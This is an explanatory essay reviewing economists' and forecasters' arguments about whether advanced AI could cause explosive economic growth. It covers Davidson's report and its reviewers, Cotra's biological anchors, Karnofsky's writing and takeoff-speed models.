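Before Davidson's report, economists who forecast growth to 2100 expected it to stay near its recent rate. In a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, experts nominated by a panel of peers gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for average growth in world income per person until 2100. Christensen's team combined the answers and fitted a normal distribution with a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. According to Davidson, the middle 80% of the experts' distribution runs from 0.60% to 3.47%. Over 80 years, incomes would rise 1.6-fold at the lower rate and 15-fold at the higher one.

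Davidson noted the experts' limited expertise and the missing long-run data, and added that the survey didn't ask about outcomes the experts thought less than 10% likely. People's 80% ranges also usually contain the truth much less than 80% of the time. The survey included a warning and practice questions to correct this bias, but he doubted they were enough.

Statistical forecasts made explosive growth look even less likely. Davidson found two papers with models in which growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average of about 2%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In such models, 30% growth is more than 25 standard deviations above the average. But they would find a constant long-run average even in data where growth clearly accelerated. If the experts relied on these models, the survey adds little independent evidence.

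The figure of 25 standard deviations is also based on growth averaging 30% over the whole period. In the earlier example of a late explosion, growth is 2% for 70 years and then 30% for ten, which averages only about 5.1%. That is 2.7 standard deviations above the survey's mean, and the fitted curve gives growth that high a chance of about 0.3%. This is still a strong forecast against explosive growth, but it relies on a part of the curve that the experts' answers don't cover.

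### The objection to growth ratios

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report, and Davidson published eight of the reviews with the reviewers' permission. Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version, while Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Phil Trammell and Ben Garfinkel commented on drafts. Because the reviews were not written for a journal, no editor decided whether Davidson had answered them adequately.

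Jones called the report balanced and praised its account of feedback loops. He also agreed that growth had risen greatly, whether gradually or in one jump. Earlier growth must have been close to zero, because if incomes had grown at modern rates for long before 1870, people further back would have been too poor to survive. Jones thought this weakened the argument that growth had already risen tenfold and could do so again, because a tiny change in a starting rate close to zero greatly alters the ratio of later growth to earlier growth.

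| Growth before the rise | Ratio to modern growth of 3% | Future growth if the ratio repeats | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 3 |

Whichever starting rate is right, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. Another rise of that size would take it to about 6%.

Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he was now less inclined to rely on it. But he imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One might have used Jones's argument to say that history supported a rise of only 0.3 points, and would have been wrong. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of world output, which would exclude rates arbitrarily close to zero.

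This rule would equally support a rise much larger than tenfold. In Roodman's data, output doubled about five times between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, at an average of 0.07% a year. Modern growth is about 43 times as fast, and another 43-fold rise would take it to about 130% a year. The story about 1600 also benefits from hindsight, since a sceptic in most earlier centuries would have been right. Davidson used it only to answer people who dismiss 30% growth because it sounds absurd. It is a good reply to them, but it is little help in estimating how likely such growth is.

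Jones then noted that with 30% growth, incomes would double about every two and a half years, so people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (the exact figure is closer to 700). American income today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve. Incomes would therefore have to grow in 25 years by a factor ten times as large as in all of history.

Davidson replied that for most of history, better technology supported more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring as much technical progress as the past 100 years at 3%. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison, but he thought the length of the growth period mattered greatly. A century of 30% growth would make people 250 billion times richer. Jones found 30% growth more plausible if Davidson meant a limited period, such as a decade.

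A decade is close to what Davidson was forecasting. His appendix puts the chance of explosive growth at about 30%, and defines explosive growth as a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which income per person grows by over 30% a year. Much of Jones's objection concerned a longer boom than this forecast requires. But Jones declined to give a probability, so it is unclear how much they still disagreed.

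### Whether people would want that much output

Vollrath was more pessimistic. Even if AI could replace people in every task, he thought the chance of explosive growth in gross world product (GWP) was roughly zero. He gave explosive growth in productivity, meaning output per unit of input, a chance of about 20%.

He considered the feedback between AI and research Davidson's best argument and didn't dispute it. If the stock of AI grew by 20% a year while the number of human researchers could grow by only 2%, he expected AI researchers to raise productivity growth about tenfold, even as ideas got harder to find. But he thought people would use much of the gain to work less. If productivity rose 30% a year and a third of that went into wages, pay would double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 could retire by 35.

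Shorter hours could cancel explosive growth only briefly. To offset productivity growth of 30% a year, the inputs to production would have to fall by 23% every year. A 40-hour week would shrink to 11 hours after five years and 3 hours after ten. Davidson also pointed out that once machines did most of the work, people could work less without reducing output. Vollrath accepted this in principle, but he thought people might also choose to own fewer machines, and asked how many robot servants one family could use.

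Vollrath saw the same limit in people's demand for other goods. When refrigerators become cheaper, people spend the savings on a holiday or surgery rather than buying ten refrigerators. Spending therefore moves toward whatever has improved least, as in Baumol's cost disease. He guessed that rapid automation would even create a market for handmade goods that people valued because they were inefficient to produce.

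Davidson answered that average world income was only about a sixth of the American average, so much of the world still wanted ordinary goods. Vollrath called this a good counterargument, but noted that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich. At that rate, average world income would reach the American average in about seven years.

As in his exchange with Jones, Davidson argued that output could keep rising until everyone lived like today's richest people. Vollrath replied that Jeff Bezos doesn't own tens of thousands of times as many refrigerators as other people, but invests most of his income and probably spends the rest on things that take a lot of labour to make, such as suits from hand-spun yarn. In Vollrath's example, 99 people each consume one unit of goods that takes one unit of input to make, and one billionaire consumes 10,000 units that take two units of input each. If everyone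 consumed like the billionaire, output per unit of input would fall slightly.

But total consumption in this example would rise 99-fold, and Davidson was trying to forecast output. The example therefore supports him if machines could supply about 100 times as many inputs, but it works against him if the goods are valuable only because people make them by hand.

By the end of the exchange, Vollrath had agreed that people might always want better health, and might therefore keep building machines for medical research. He was sure productivity would reach a ceiling, but accepted that it might be 100 or 1,000 times today's level. At 30% growth a year, productivity would take about 18 years to reach the lower ceiling and 26 to reach the higher one. These concessions are hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of such growth, although growth might slow well before productivity reached either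 level.

Gaggl calculated how long 30% annual growth could last before people reached the most they could consume. He set that maximum at $4 billion per person a year, roughly how much Bill Gates's fortune grew from 2017 to 2018. Average world output per person was about $23,000, so reaching the maximum would take 46 years at 30% growth, compared with more than 600 years at 2%. If the population grew to 100 billion, it would take about 56 years at 30% growth. He doubted that super-exponential growth could continue over the very long run, but found explosive growth for a few decades conceivable.

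His maximum is probably too high, because a rise in wealth isn't the same as consumption. If people wanted no more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, 30% growth would bring average output to that level in about 14 years. That is still longer than the ten years in Davidson's definition. Davidson suggested that better technology might let growth continue longer than Gaggl had calculated. Gaggl agreed, but noted that once people had enough, new inventions might make them happier without adding to GWP.

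### Why patterns in past growth may not last

Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, distrusted both of the trends that Davidson compared. Growth models summarize many processes that economists don't fully understand, so nobody knows how long the patterns will hold. He used the size of living things as an example. For billions of years all organisms were single cells, then multicellular organisms appeared, and eventually dinosaurs. Someone who extrapolated that acceleration would expect today's animals to be large enough to reach the Moon.

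Korinek thought that several unrelated processes might have caused growth to accelerate over the past few thousand years, and that the steady growth that followed might also be a coincidence. He gave some weight to each trend continuing and significant weight to the possibility that neither would. Davidson agreed, and revised the report to make clear that all the growth models might leave out something important.

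Vollrath made a similar point using the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate, she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds by age 18. He thought the report treated accelerating growth as the default and argued that it should instead start from growth of 1–4% a year and explain what could change that. Davidson said he had meant to present two competing trends, and he edited the abstract. The comparison with a child is limited because doctors have seen many children stop growing and know much about why, while no one has seen an economy reach a final size.

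Korinek also changed how Davidson stated his main argument. The draft had focused on whether the labour force would grow with output. Korinek suggested asking more generally which inputs people could accumulate and whether those inputs together had increasing returns. With this framing, economists don't need to agree on whether an AI system counts as labour or capital, only on whether people can use output to make more of it.

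Korinek added that AI could change which inputs matter, making it dangerous to extrapolate from existing growth patterns. He expected that access to energy might limit the growth of AI systems in the short term. He also questioned how well GWP would measure an economy in which AI systems used much of the output.

Neither Korinek nor Vollrath fully accepted Davidson's argument that steady growth is suspicious because most models need an exact condition to produce it. Korinek replied that any theory with predictive power restricts the data in this way, and that Newtonian physics does so very strictly. He judged such a condition by whether it was plausible and fitted the evidence. Vollrath thought economists had largely moved on from the models with the least plausible conditions. He argued that semi-endogenous models link productivity growth to growth in the number of researchers, whether or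 not that number grows at a steady rate. He accepted that slower population growth would probably slow productivity growth too. The criticism therefore weakens the case for doubting steady growth merely because a model needs an exact condition, but it does little to weaken Davidson's forecast of stagnation without advanced AI.

In a later comment, Davidson acknowledged that two reviewers had given explosive growth much lower probabilities than he had, but said he still disagreed with them for the reasons in his replies. He also thought the reviews were more positive than a critic had implied. Both statements are fair, because a reviewer could value the analysis and still reject its forecast.

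### Clancy and Besiroglu on full automation

In 2023 the magazine Asterisk published a debate on explosive growth between Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and associate director of Epoch, which studies trends in AI. Clancy was the sceptic. They considered AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Clancy took this to mean growth of about 20% a year in income per person. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance, while Clancy gave it 10–20%, mostly for growth near that threshold.

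Clancy explained his doubts by applying the task-based model of Aghion and his co-authors to invention. In the model, every task takes 1% more hours each year because innovation gets harder. Machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining ones. The extra workers make up for the extra difficulty, and growth stays at 2%. For growth to explode, machines would have to take over tasks much faster than before, or take over every task.

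Besiroglu replied that AI could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. To check this, the table shows what the bottleneck formula given earlier yields if all tasks are equally important, AI does three-quarters of them in unlimited quantities, and everyone works on the rest.

| Elasticity between tasks | Total rise in output | Average growth if the change takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years | If it takes 100 years |
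|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7-fold | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.67 | 64-fold | 52% | 15% | 4% |

With an elasticity of 0.5 or 0.67, the rise in output falls within Besiroglu's range. But the speed of the change matters at least as much as its size. He thought explosive growth was likely if the shift to extensive automation took decades rather than a century. In this calculation, a 30-year shift isn't fast enough to produce 20% growth by itself. Reaching that rate would also require other sources of growth, such as AI systems speeding up research or people investing the extra output in more machines.

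Clancy pointed out that machines had already taken over much of the work of dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators without speeding up growth. Besiroglu answered that engineers used to redesign one process at a time, whereas more computing power could make a single AI system better at many tasks at once. He estimated that the computing power used to train AI had increased 100-million-fold in a decade, although the six-month doubling time he gave implies only about a million-fold. Clancy replied that this increase hadn't yet sped up economic growth.

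Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. Crops take time to grow, and an AI system might have to learn an undocumented job at the pace of a human apprentice. People pay to see live performers, and new buildings need planning permission. In politics and advertising, rivals could use AI against one another without making anyone better off. He didn't think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but he expected that together they would.

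Besiroglu thought people would find ways around many of these limits on growth. A company could test tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of launching one and waiting a year to try an improved design. Simulations could replace some experiments. He argued that anyone who claims a scarce material would limit growth must show that the economy needs it, that nothing can replace it and that people can't greatly increase its supply. He was less sure about regulation, but the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year, which would reduce it to a ten-thousandth within a decade and make restrictions hard to enforce. The value of AI would also give people strong reasons to remove the restrictions.

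Clancy called many of these replies speculative. He also noticed that some of the political arguments assumed that AI would be very powerful, which was part of the debate. This is a fair criticism of the claim that AI's enormous economic value will overcome regulation, since regulation might stop AI from becoming that valuable.

His most general objection was that forecasts from growth models aren't reliable so far outside past experience. He suggested that if careful reasoning can't reveal much about a transformed economy, a technology that supplies more reasoning may change the world less than many people expect. That seems too pessimistic about AI, because failing to forecast an economy is weak evidence that someone can't invent a better battery. Besiroglu accepted that extreme confidence in explosive growth was unjustified and said a probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

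### Where the disagreement remains

The table compares views on what would happen after people built sufficiently capable AI. The exact assumptions differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Person | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Growth of over 30% a year | About 60% |
| Besiroglu | Ten times past growth for a decade | 65% |
| Clancy | Ten times past growth for a decade | 10–20% |
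| Vollrath | Explosive growth in output | Near zero |
| Vollrath | Explosive growth in productivity | About 20% |

Everyone in the table assumes that capable AI exists, so these differences don't come from forecasts of when it will arrive. Clancy mainly doubted that machines would quickly take over all the important tasks, even once AI could do them. Much of his disagreement with Besiroglu is therefore about how soon full automation would happen in practice. Vollrath's doubts about demand would remain even if machines did everything. Neither Clancy nor Vollrath rejected the basic mechanism, in which more output funds more AI workers, who find more ideas, but both thought the models left out forces that would weaken it.

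Ege Erdil and Besiroglu published a longer review of the arguments, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, in September 2023. It examines whether wide use of advanced AI might raise growth to about ten times the rates common in today's richest economies. They considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks and physical limits, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Open Philanthropy supported the project, and Davidson and Korinek gave feedback, so the review is not a fully independent check on Davidson's report.

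Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains a far smaller estimate because it addresses a different question, which is how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66%. Even if AI cut the cost of every task by 14%, the same method would give a gain of only 14%. Davidson's scenario requires AI that replaces workers and helps to invent new technology, not just tools that make existing work somewhat cheaper. Acemoglu's result is a reason to expect modest gains from AI with limited uses, but it doesn't test Davidson's claim about full automation.

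Other economists were less certain about AI's effects. Asterisk cites a survey in which only 20% of economic experts believed that AI developed over the next ten years would affect growth more than the internet had, while 61% were uncertain. American growth stayed close to its long-run trend as the internet spread, so AI could have a much larger effect than the internet and still leave growth far below 30%.

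## How the growth reports were used in AI timelines and grantmaking

The economists who reviewed Davidson's report mostly debated how capable AI would affect growth. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know when someone might build such AI, and it took its estimates from other research. It used the growth reports mainly to check whether those estimates were plausible.

### Cotra's date from computing power

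Cotra wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she had worked on her draft mainly between May 2019 and July 2020. She posted it in September 2020, nine months before Davidson published his growth report, so the draft's probabilities can't have come from his work. Roodman's paper appeared while she was finishing, but her calculation doesn't use his curve.

In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview for an AI safety podcast, Cotra explained why she defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. She wanted to avoid arguments about whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could love. But the definition didn't describe a system whose cost she could estimate, so she asked when someone could afford to train a single model that would make growth about ten times as fast if people ran copies of it everywhere.

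Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a computer would need about 10^15 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) a second to match the human brain. His central argument is that each synapse, or connection between neurons, fires about once a second and does the work of one to ten operations each time. Cotra reduced the requirement tenfold because a transformative model could lack some human abilities. She then raised it about a hundredfold because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. The model would therefore need about ten times as much computation per second as the brain.

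Cotra used six "biological anchors" to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model. Three of them extrapolate from how the computation needed for training rises with model size, and give totals from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. Her full distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she also assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being much too low. She then estimated when training would become affordable, which gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and the 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 that Davidson set out to check.

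The date when training a transformative model becomes affordable is only a proxy for the date when AI transforms the economy. Cotra told AXRP that several specialized models might together transform the economy sooner, or that a lack of training data might delay the transformation.

Cotra's calculation also assumes that a "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a person, would be enough to make growth ten times as fast. Davidson later gave this assumption a probability of about 60%. His blog post treats Cotra's 80% as the chance of human-level AI by 2100. If that reading and his 60% are both right, the chance of AI that meets her growth definition by then is below 50%. Her figures are therefore easier to defend as forecasts of AI capabilities than as forecasts of growth.

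### Davidson's estimate from historical analogies

Davidson had already made his own forecast, which deliberately ignored most of the evidence Cotra used. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he estimated when researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much labour and computing power researchers were using and that they had not yet succeeded.

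The simplest way to make such a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If each year is a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n+2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

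However, the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance in their first year and more than 90% within a decade. Davidson said these chances were too high in a reply to a reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, his summary for the Effective Altruism Forum. The average milestone had taken over 50 years, even among the best examples he could find of quick and dramatic technical progress.

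He preferred a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year, based on other ambitious technologies that a serious field of research had tried to build. After n years without success, the annual chance is 1/(300+n), which gives a total chance of only 4% by 2036. He also tried counting percentage increases in research labour or computing power as trials instead of years. Both were growing fast, so this allowed more trials before 2036.

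| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A rise in total research labour | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A rise in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson initially gave each method a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimates of the chance of AGI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 5% to 35% by 2100. He found that 64 years of failure to build AGI were weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. To put the chance by 2036 below about 5%, someone would have needed to expect in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

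Davidson's 20% probability of AGI by 2100 and Cotra's 80% probability of transformative AI by then differ mainly because they draw on different evidence. Davidson's method treats more computing power as allowing more attempts, with no particular amount making success likely, while Cotra's treats success as likely once people can afford the computation that her comparison with the brain requires. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so anyone who finds that comparison informative should raise it. AGI is also a slightly harder target, since the AI system Cotra forecasts could be somewhat less capable than a person.

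Davidson drew on both forecasts in the growth report. Open Philanthropy puts the probability of AI able to replace human workers by 2080 at about 70% using Cotra's method and 15% using Davidson's. A survey of AI researchers gave about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson settled on 45%. None of these estimates comes from a model of economic growth. His growth forecast depended on AI timelines, so it can't also be evidence for them.

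### Why a growth curve can't date AI

Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth, but this is not independent support for Cotra's median of about 2050. The model assumes that labour grows along with output, which on Davidson's account would become true again only with AI workers. To trust the date, a forecaster would therefore have to assume that AI able to replace people already exists.

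Suppose such AI arrives in 2035 in one possible future and in 2095 in another. The historical data up to 2019 are the same in both, so Roodman's curve gives 2043 for each, and a forecaster can't use it to tell which future to expect.

Davidson raised this problem himself when he sent Korinek a draft, asking whether it meant that nobody should use the models to predict transformative AI, even as one method among many. Korinek agreed that the existing growth process couldn't predict the arrival of transformative AI. A forecast would need some slow process that had been making labour easier to replace for two centuries and would eventually lead to a take-off, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data. He thought growth models were still useful for identifying what to watch, namely whether the economy is moving toward increasing returns to the inputs that people can accumulate.

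Jones and Tonetti later tried to measure something like this by estimating how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, but their figures rely on a chatbot's judgements.

People who doubt that smaller families ended the acceleration in economic growth can still give Roodman's curve some weight as a forecast. If the acceleration stopped for another reason, it might resume without AI. Someone who gave this a 10% chance could use Davidson's corrected version of the model, which has a median of 2082, and add about five percentage points to their probability of explosive growth by that year. The original date of 2043 deserves even less weight because that version starts from too high a growth rate. The long historical record is still useful evidence against the claim that growth can't rise far above its present rate.

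### Karnofsky's "most important century"

Karnofsky brought the growth research to a wider audience in 2021 with *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that advanced AI could bring explosive growth and scientific progress, and that the transition might shape civilization for billions of years. He drew on Roodman's work for the history of accelerating growth, and on Davidson's to support the claim that AI able to do research could speed up growth again.

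Karnofsky based his dates for transformative AI mainly on Cotra's biological anchors. He put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which was somewhat later than Cotra's forecast. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He focused on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. His definition doesn't include a growth rate, so evidence of steady growth couldn't refute his forecast as directly as it could Cotra's.

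One chapter, "This Can't Go On", argues that even present growth can't last, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. The table shows the arithmetic, using a generous round figure of 10^70 atoms. Its last column shows how long growth would take to produce one economy of today's size for every atom.

| Annual growth | Rise in output from 2021 to 2100 | Years until output is 10^70 times as large |
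|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5-fold | 8,100 |
| 3% | 10-fold | 5,500 |
| 30% | A billion-fold | 610 |

Output measures value, so people could keep getting richer for a while by making better use of the same atoms. But it is hard to see how a single atom could support many economies of today's size, and the argument that growth must eventually end is convincing.

The limit set by the finite number of atoms doesn't show that growth will change soon. An economy could grow by 2% a year until 2100 and for thousands of years afterwards without reaching it. If 2% growth were equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,100 years, the chance of it ending in the next 80 would be about 1%. The limit doesn't make an explosion more likely either, because faster growth would reach it sooner. Cold Takes lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as the outcomes to expect, and all three are consistent with the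 limit.

Karnofsky also relied on the fact that growth is close to its highest rate in history. This is a better reason to think the present might be unusual, because fast growth has lasted only a few centuries out of more than 10,000 years. He still needed Davidson's mechanism to argue for an explosion and Cotra's dates to place it in this century.

### What can be documented about grants

In his blog post, Davidson gave the official reason for the growth research, which was that the larger AI's impact might be and the sooner it might come, the stronger the case for spending money on it. He wrote that the work was relevant both to how much to prioritize AI risk over other causes and to choices within that area. Open Philanthropy listed the post under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" but filed another of his reports, on the social returns to productivity growth, under "Global Health & Wellbeing",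 so the AI programme wasn't the only one interested in growth economics.

Cotra told AXRP that the most important question about timelines was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk relative to other threats to humanity, and more into such threats relative to other causes. It could also fund more specific work, because it would have a fair chance of knowing which institutions would build the technology and what kind of model they would use.

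If she had found no plausible case for the next 30 years, slower approaches would have become more attractive. Her examples were working with high-school students, trying to influence political parties, and supporting broad education in rationality and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy would also have talked much less about AI, because the people who would eventually build it might still be children or not yet born.

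Open Philanthropy had already been betting on the shorter timeline, in line with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, before Cotra wrote *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Her research supported this existing strategy, and when she posted the draft she warned that its conclusions didn't yet reflect the organization's "institutional view".

The growth report gave even less support to the near-term case (the next 10 to 20 years), which Cotra considered most important for decisions. Davidson concluded that economic data were a reason to doubt explosive growth within about two decades, and his case for such growth was strongest for the second half of the century. His report could still be used to answer an economist's objection to the longer-range forecasts.

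Open Philanthropy later supported outside research that built on the report, including Erdil and Besiroglu's review, also published as *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). In 2023 it also held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two questions asked for the probability of AGI by 2043, which matches Roodman's median but was also a round 20 years away. One of the two top prizes went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who challenged Open Philanthropy's timelines by arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

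These statements and awards show why Open Philanthropy paid for the growth research and that it kept funding work on the question. They don't show that Roodman's or Davidson's results affected the size of any AI safety grant. It is reasonable to infer that Davidson's report made staff more comfortable with forecasts that had seemed extraordinary. But the growth models did not lead the organization to fund AI safety, since that funding began before them.

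### How forecasters argue about dates in 2026

Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes Cotra's draft as the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. It credits her with predicting the current AI boom and introducing ideas such as "time horizons". In her draft, the term referred to how long a model must work on a task before its trainers can tell whether it did well, which affects the cost of training. Forecasters now use the term mainly for a measurement of finished systems.

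The research organization METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, most of which are in software. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, going from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, would take just over a year. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet check whether the trend continues beyond that length.

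The other main argument is that progress in AI could speed up before the rest of the economy changes much, if AI systems can do more of the work of building their successors. This is the feedback in Davidson's report, confined to a single industry. Companies can measure it directly, which is an advantage, although they made most of the measurements so far themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

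Neither argument needs a growth rate, and definitions have also moved away from using one. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Growth thresholds remain useful for describing what happens after such AI arrives, including in models of how fast its effects would spread. A forecaster can expect automated researchers by 2028 and still doubt that growth will reach 30% this century, because factories, energy supplies and regulations may change much more slowly than software.

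A growth threshold could also miss the arrival of transformative AI. Korinek pointed out that gross world product counts goods that people consume or invest in, while much of the energy and maintenance that AI systems use would count only as intermediate inputs. If AI systems also made energy more expensive for people, measured output could stagnate during a take-off. He considered this one of his central scenarios.

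## How growth equations entered forecasts of takeoff speed

AI researchers use "takeoff speed" to mean how quickly the world would change around the arrival of human-level AI. Forecasters would need to estimate this even if they knew when human-level AI would arrive. In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by world output, and forecasters have since adopted more and more of the growth economists' equations. Much of this work now applies the equations to a feedback loop in the software inside a few AI companies, rather than one spanning the whole economy.

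### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasted a fast takeoff, meaning a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore involves growth of 19% a year, about six times today's rate, while a one-year doubling means growth of 100%.

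AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, compares Christiano's definition of slow takeoff with the terms in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

The older picture of takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the explosion might last months or years, or days or seconds (cited in Davidson and Houlden, 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*). In this picture, one system improves itself while the rest of the world changes little. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*,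 thought the real disagreement was about the period before anyone builds powerful AI. He expected weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world by the time powerful AI is built.

Growth equations can describe both a takeoff across the whole economy and one inside a single laboratory, which makes the two comparable. Each is a feedback loop in which a product helps to make more of itself. The outcome in each case depends on whether each round of the loop takes more or less time than the last.

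If world output kept following the smooth historical curve in Roodman's model, takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition. With Roodman's B of 0.552, each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling would end more than five years before the first one-year doubling began. Takeoff would be fast only if B were above 2, which would make each doubling take less than a quarter as long as the last. A fast takeoff requires a new feedback loop far stronger than the historical one, or AI that has little effect on output until very late.

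### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson built a detailed model of the transition in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can change the assumptions.

The central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation that goes into an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Companies can also raise effective compute by buying more chips or designing better ones. Davidson modeled hardware research and software research with equations like the one growth economists use for technology in general, in which ideas get harder to find.

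More effective compute in training produces AI that can do more tasks, and companies need further computing power to run it. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services, but the tasks people still do limit the gains in each. Automation in the wider economy raises output, which pays for more chips, and automation in research improves chips and software. Both increase effective compute, so AI can take over more tasks.

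Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks that people do for pay, weighted by economic value, to when it could do 100%. His median estimate was about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the first 20%. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in four years. If automation raised that growth to thirtyfold in the second year and 100-fold in the third, the same gap would close in a little under three years, and a 100-fold gap would close in less than two.

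The total computation needed for full automation also affects takeoff speed. If it is small, companies can reach full automation quickly by spending more on existing chips. If it is large, they must wait for better chips and software, so the speed depends more on the returns to research and on how much unautomated tasks slow progress. Nobody has measured the gap or the total requirement, because nobody has built AI that can do every cognitive task. The median of three years therefore mostly reflects Davidson's judgements about those two numbers.

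The model keeps reinvestment of output, the rising difficulty of finding ideas and bottleneck tasks from growth theory. It drops Roodman's historical curve, and it measures takeoff by what AI could do rather than by how fast output grows. Companies might take years to put such AI to work, so a three-year gap between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do 100% doesn't show whether a takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition.

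### From research in general to research on software

New chip factories take years to build, but a programmer can change software in an afternoon. A loop that needed only better software could therefore run much faster than one that also needed more hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* analyses such a loop using the research equation that Chad Jones proposed for the whole economy in 1995:

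growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software instead of technology in general, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and it equals 1−φ in the notation used earlier. As before, λ allows for duplicated work. The important quantity is the ratio

r = λ/β

which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort counts all the work so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people. If r is 2, doubling the total amount of research makes software four times as efficient.

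Now suppose AI does all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, which means that r is greater than 1.

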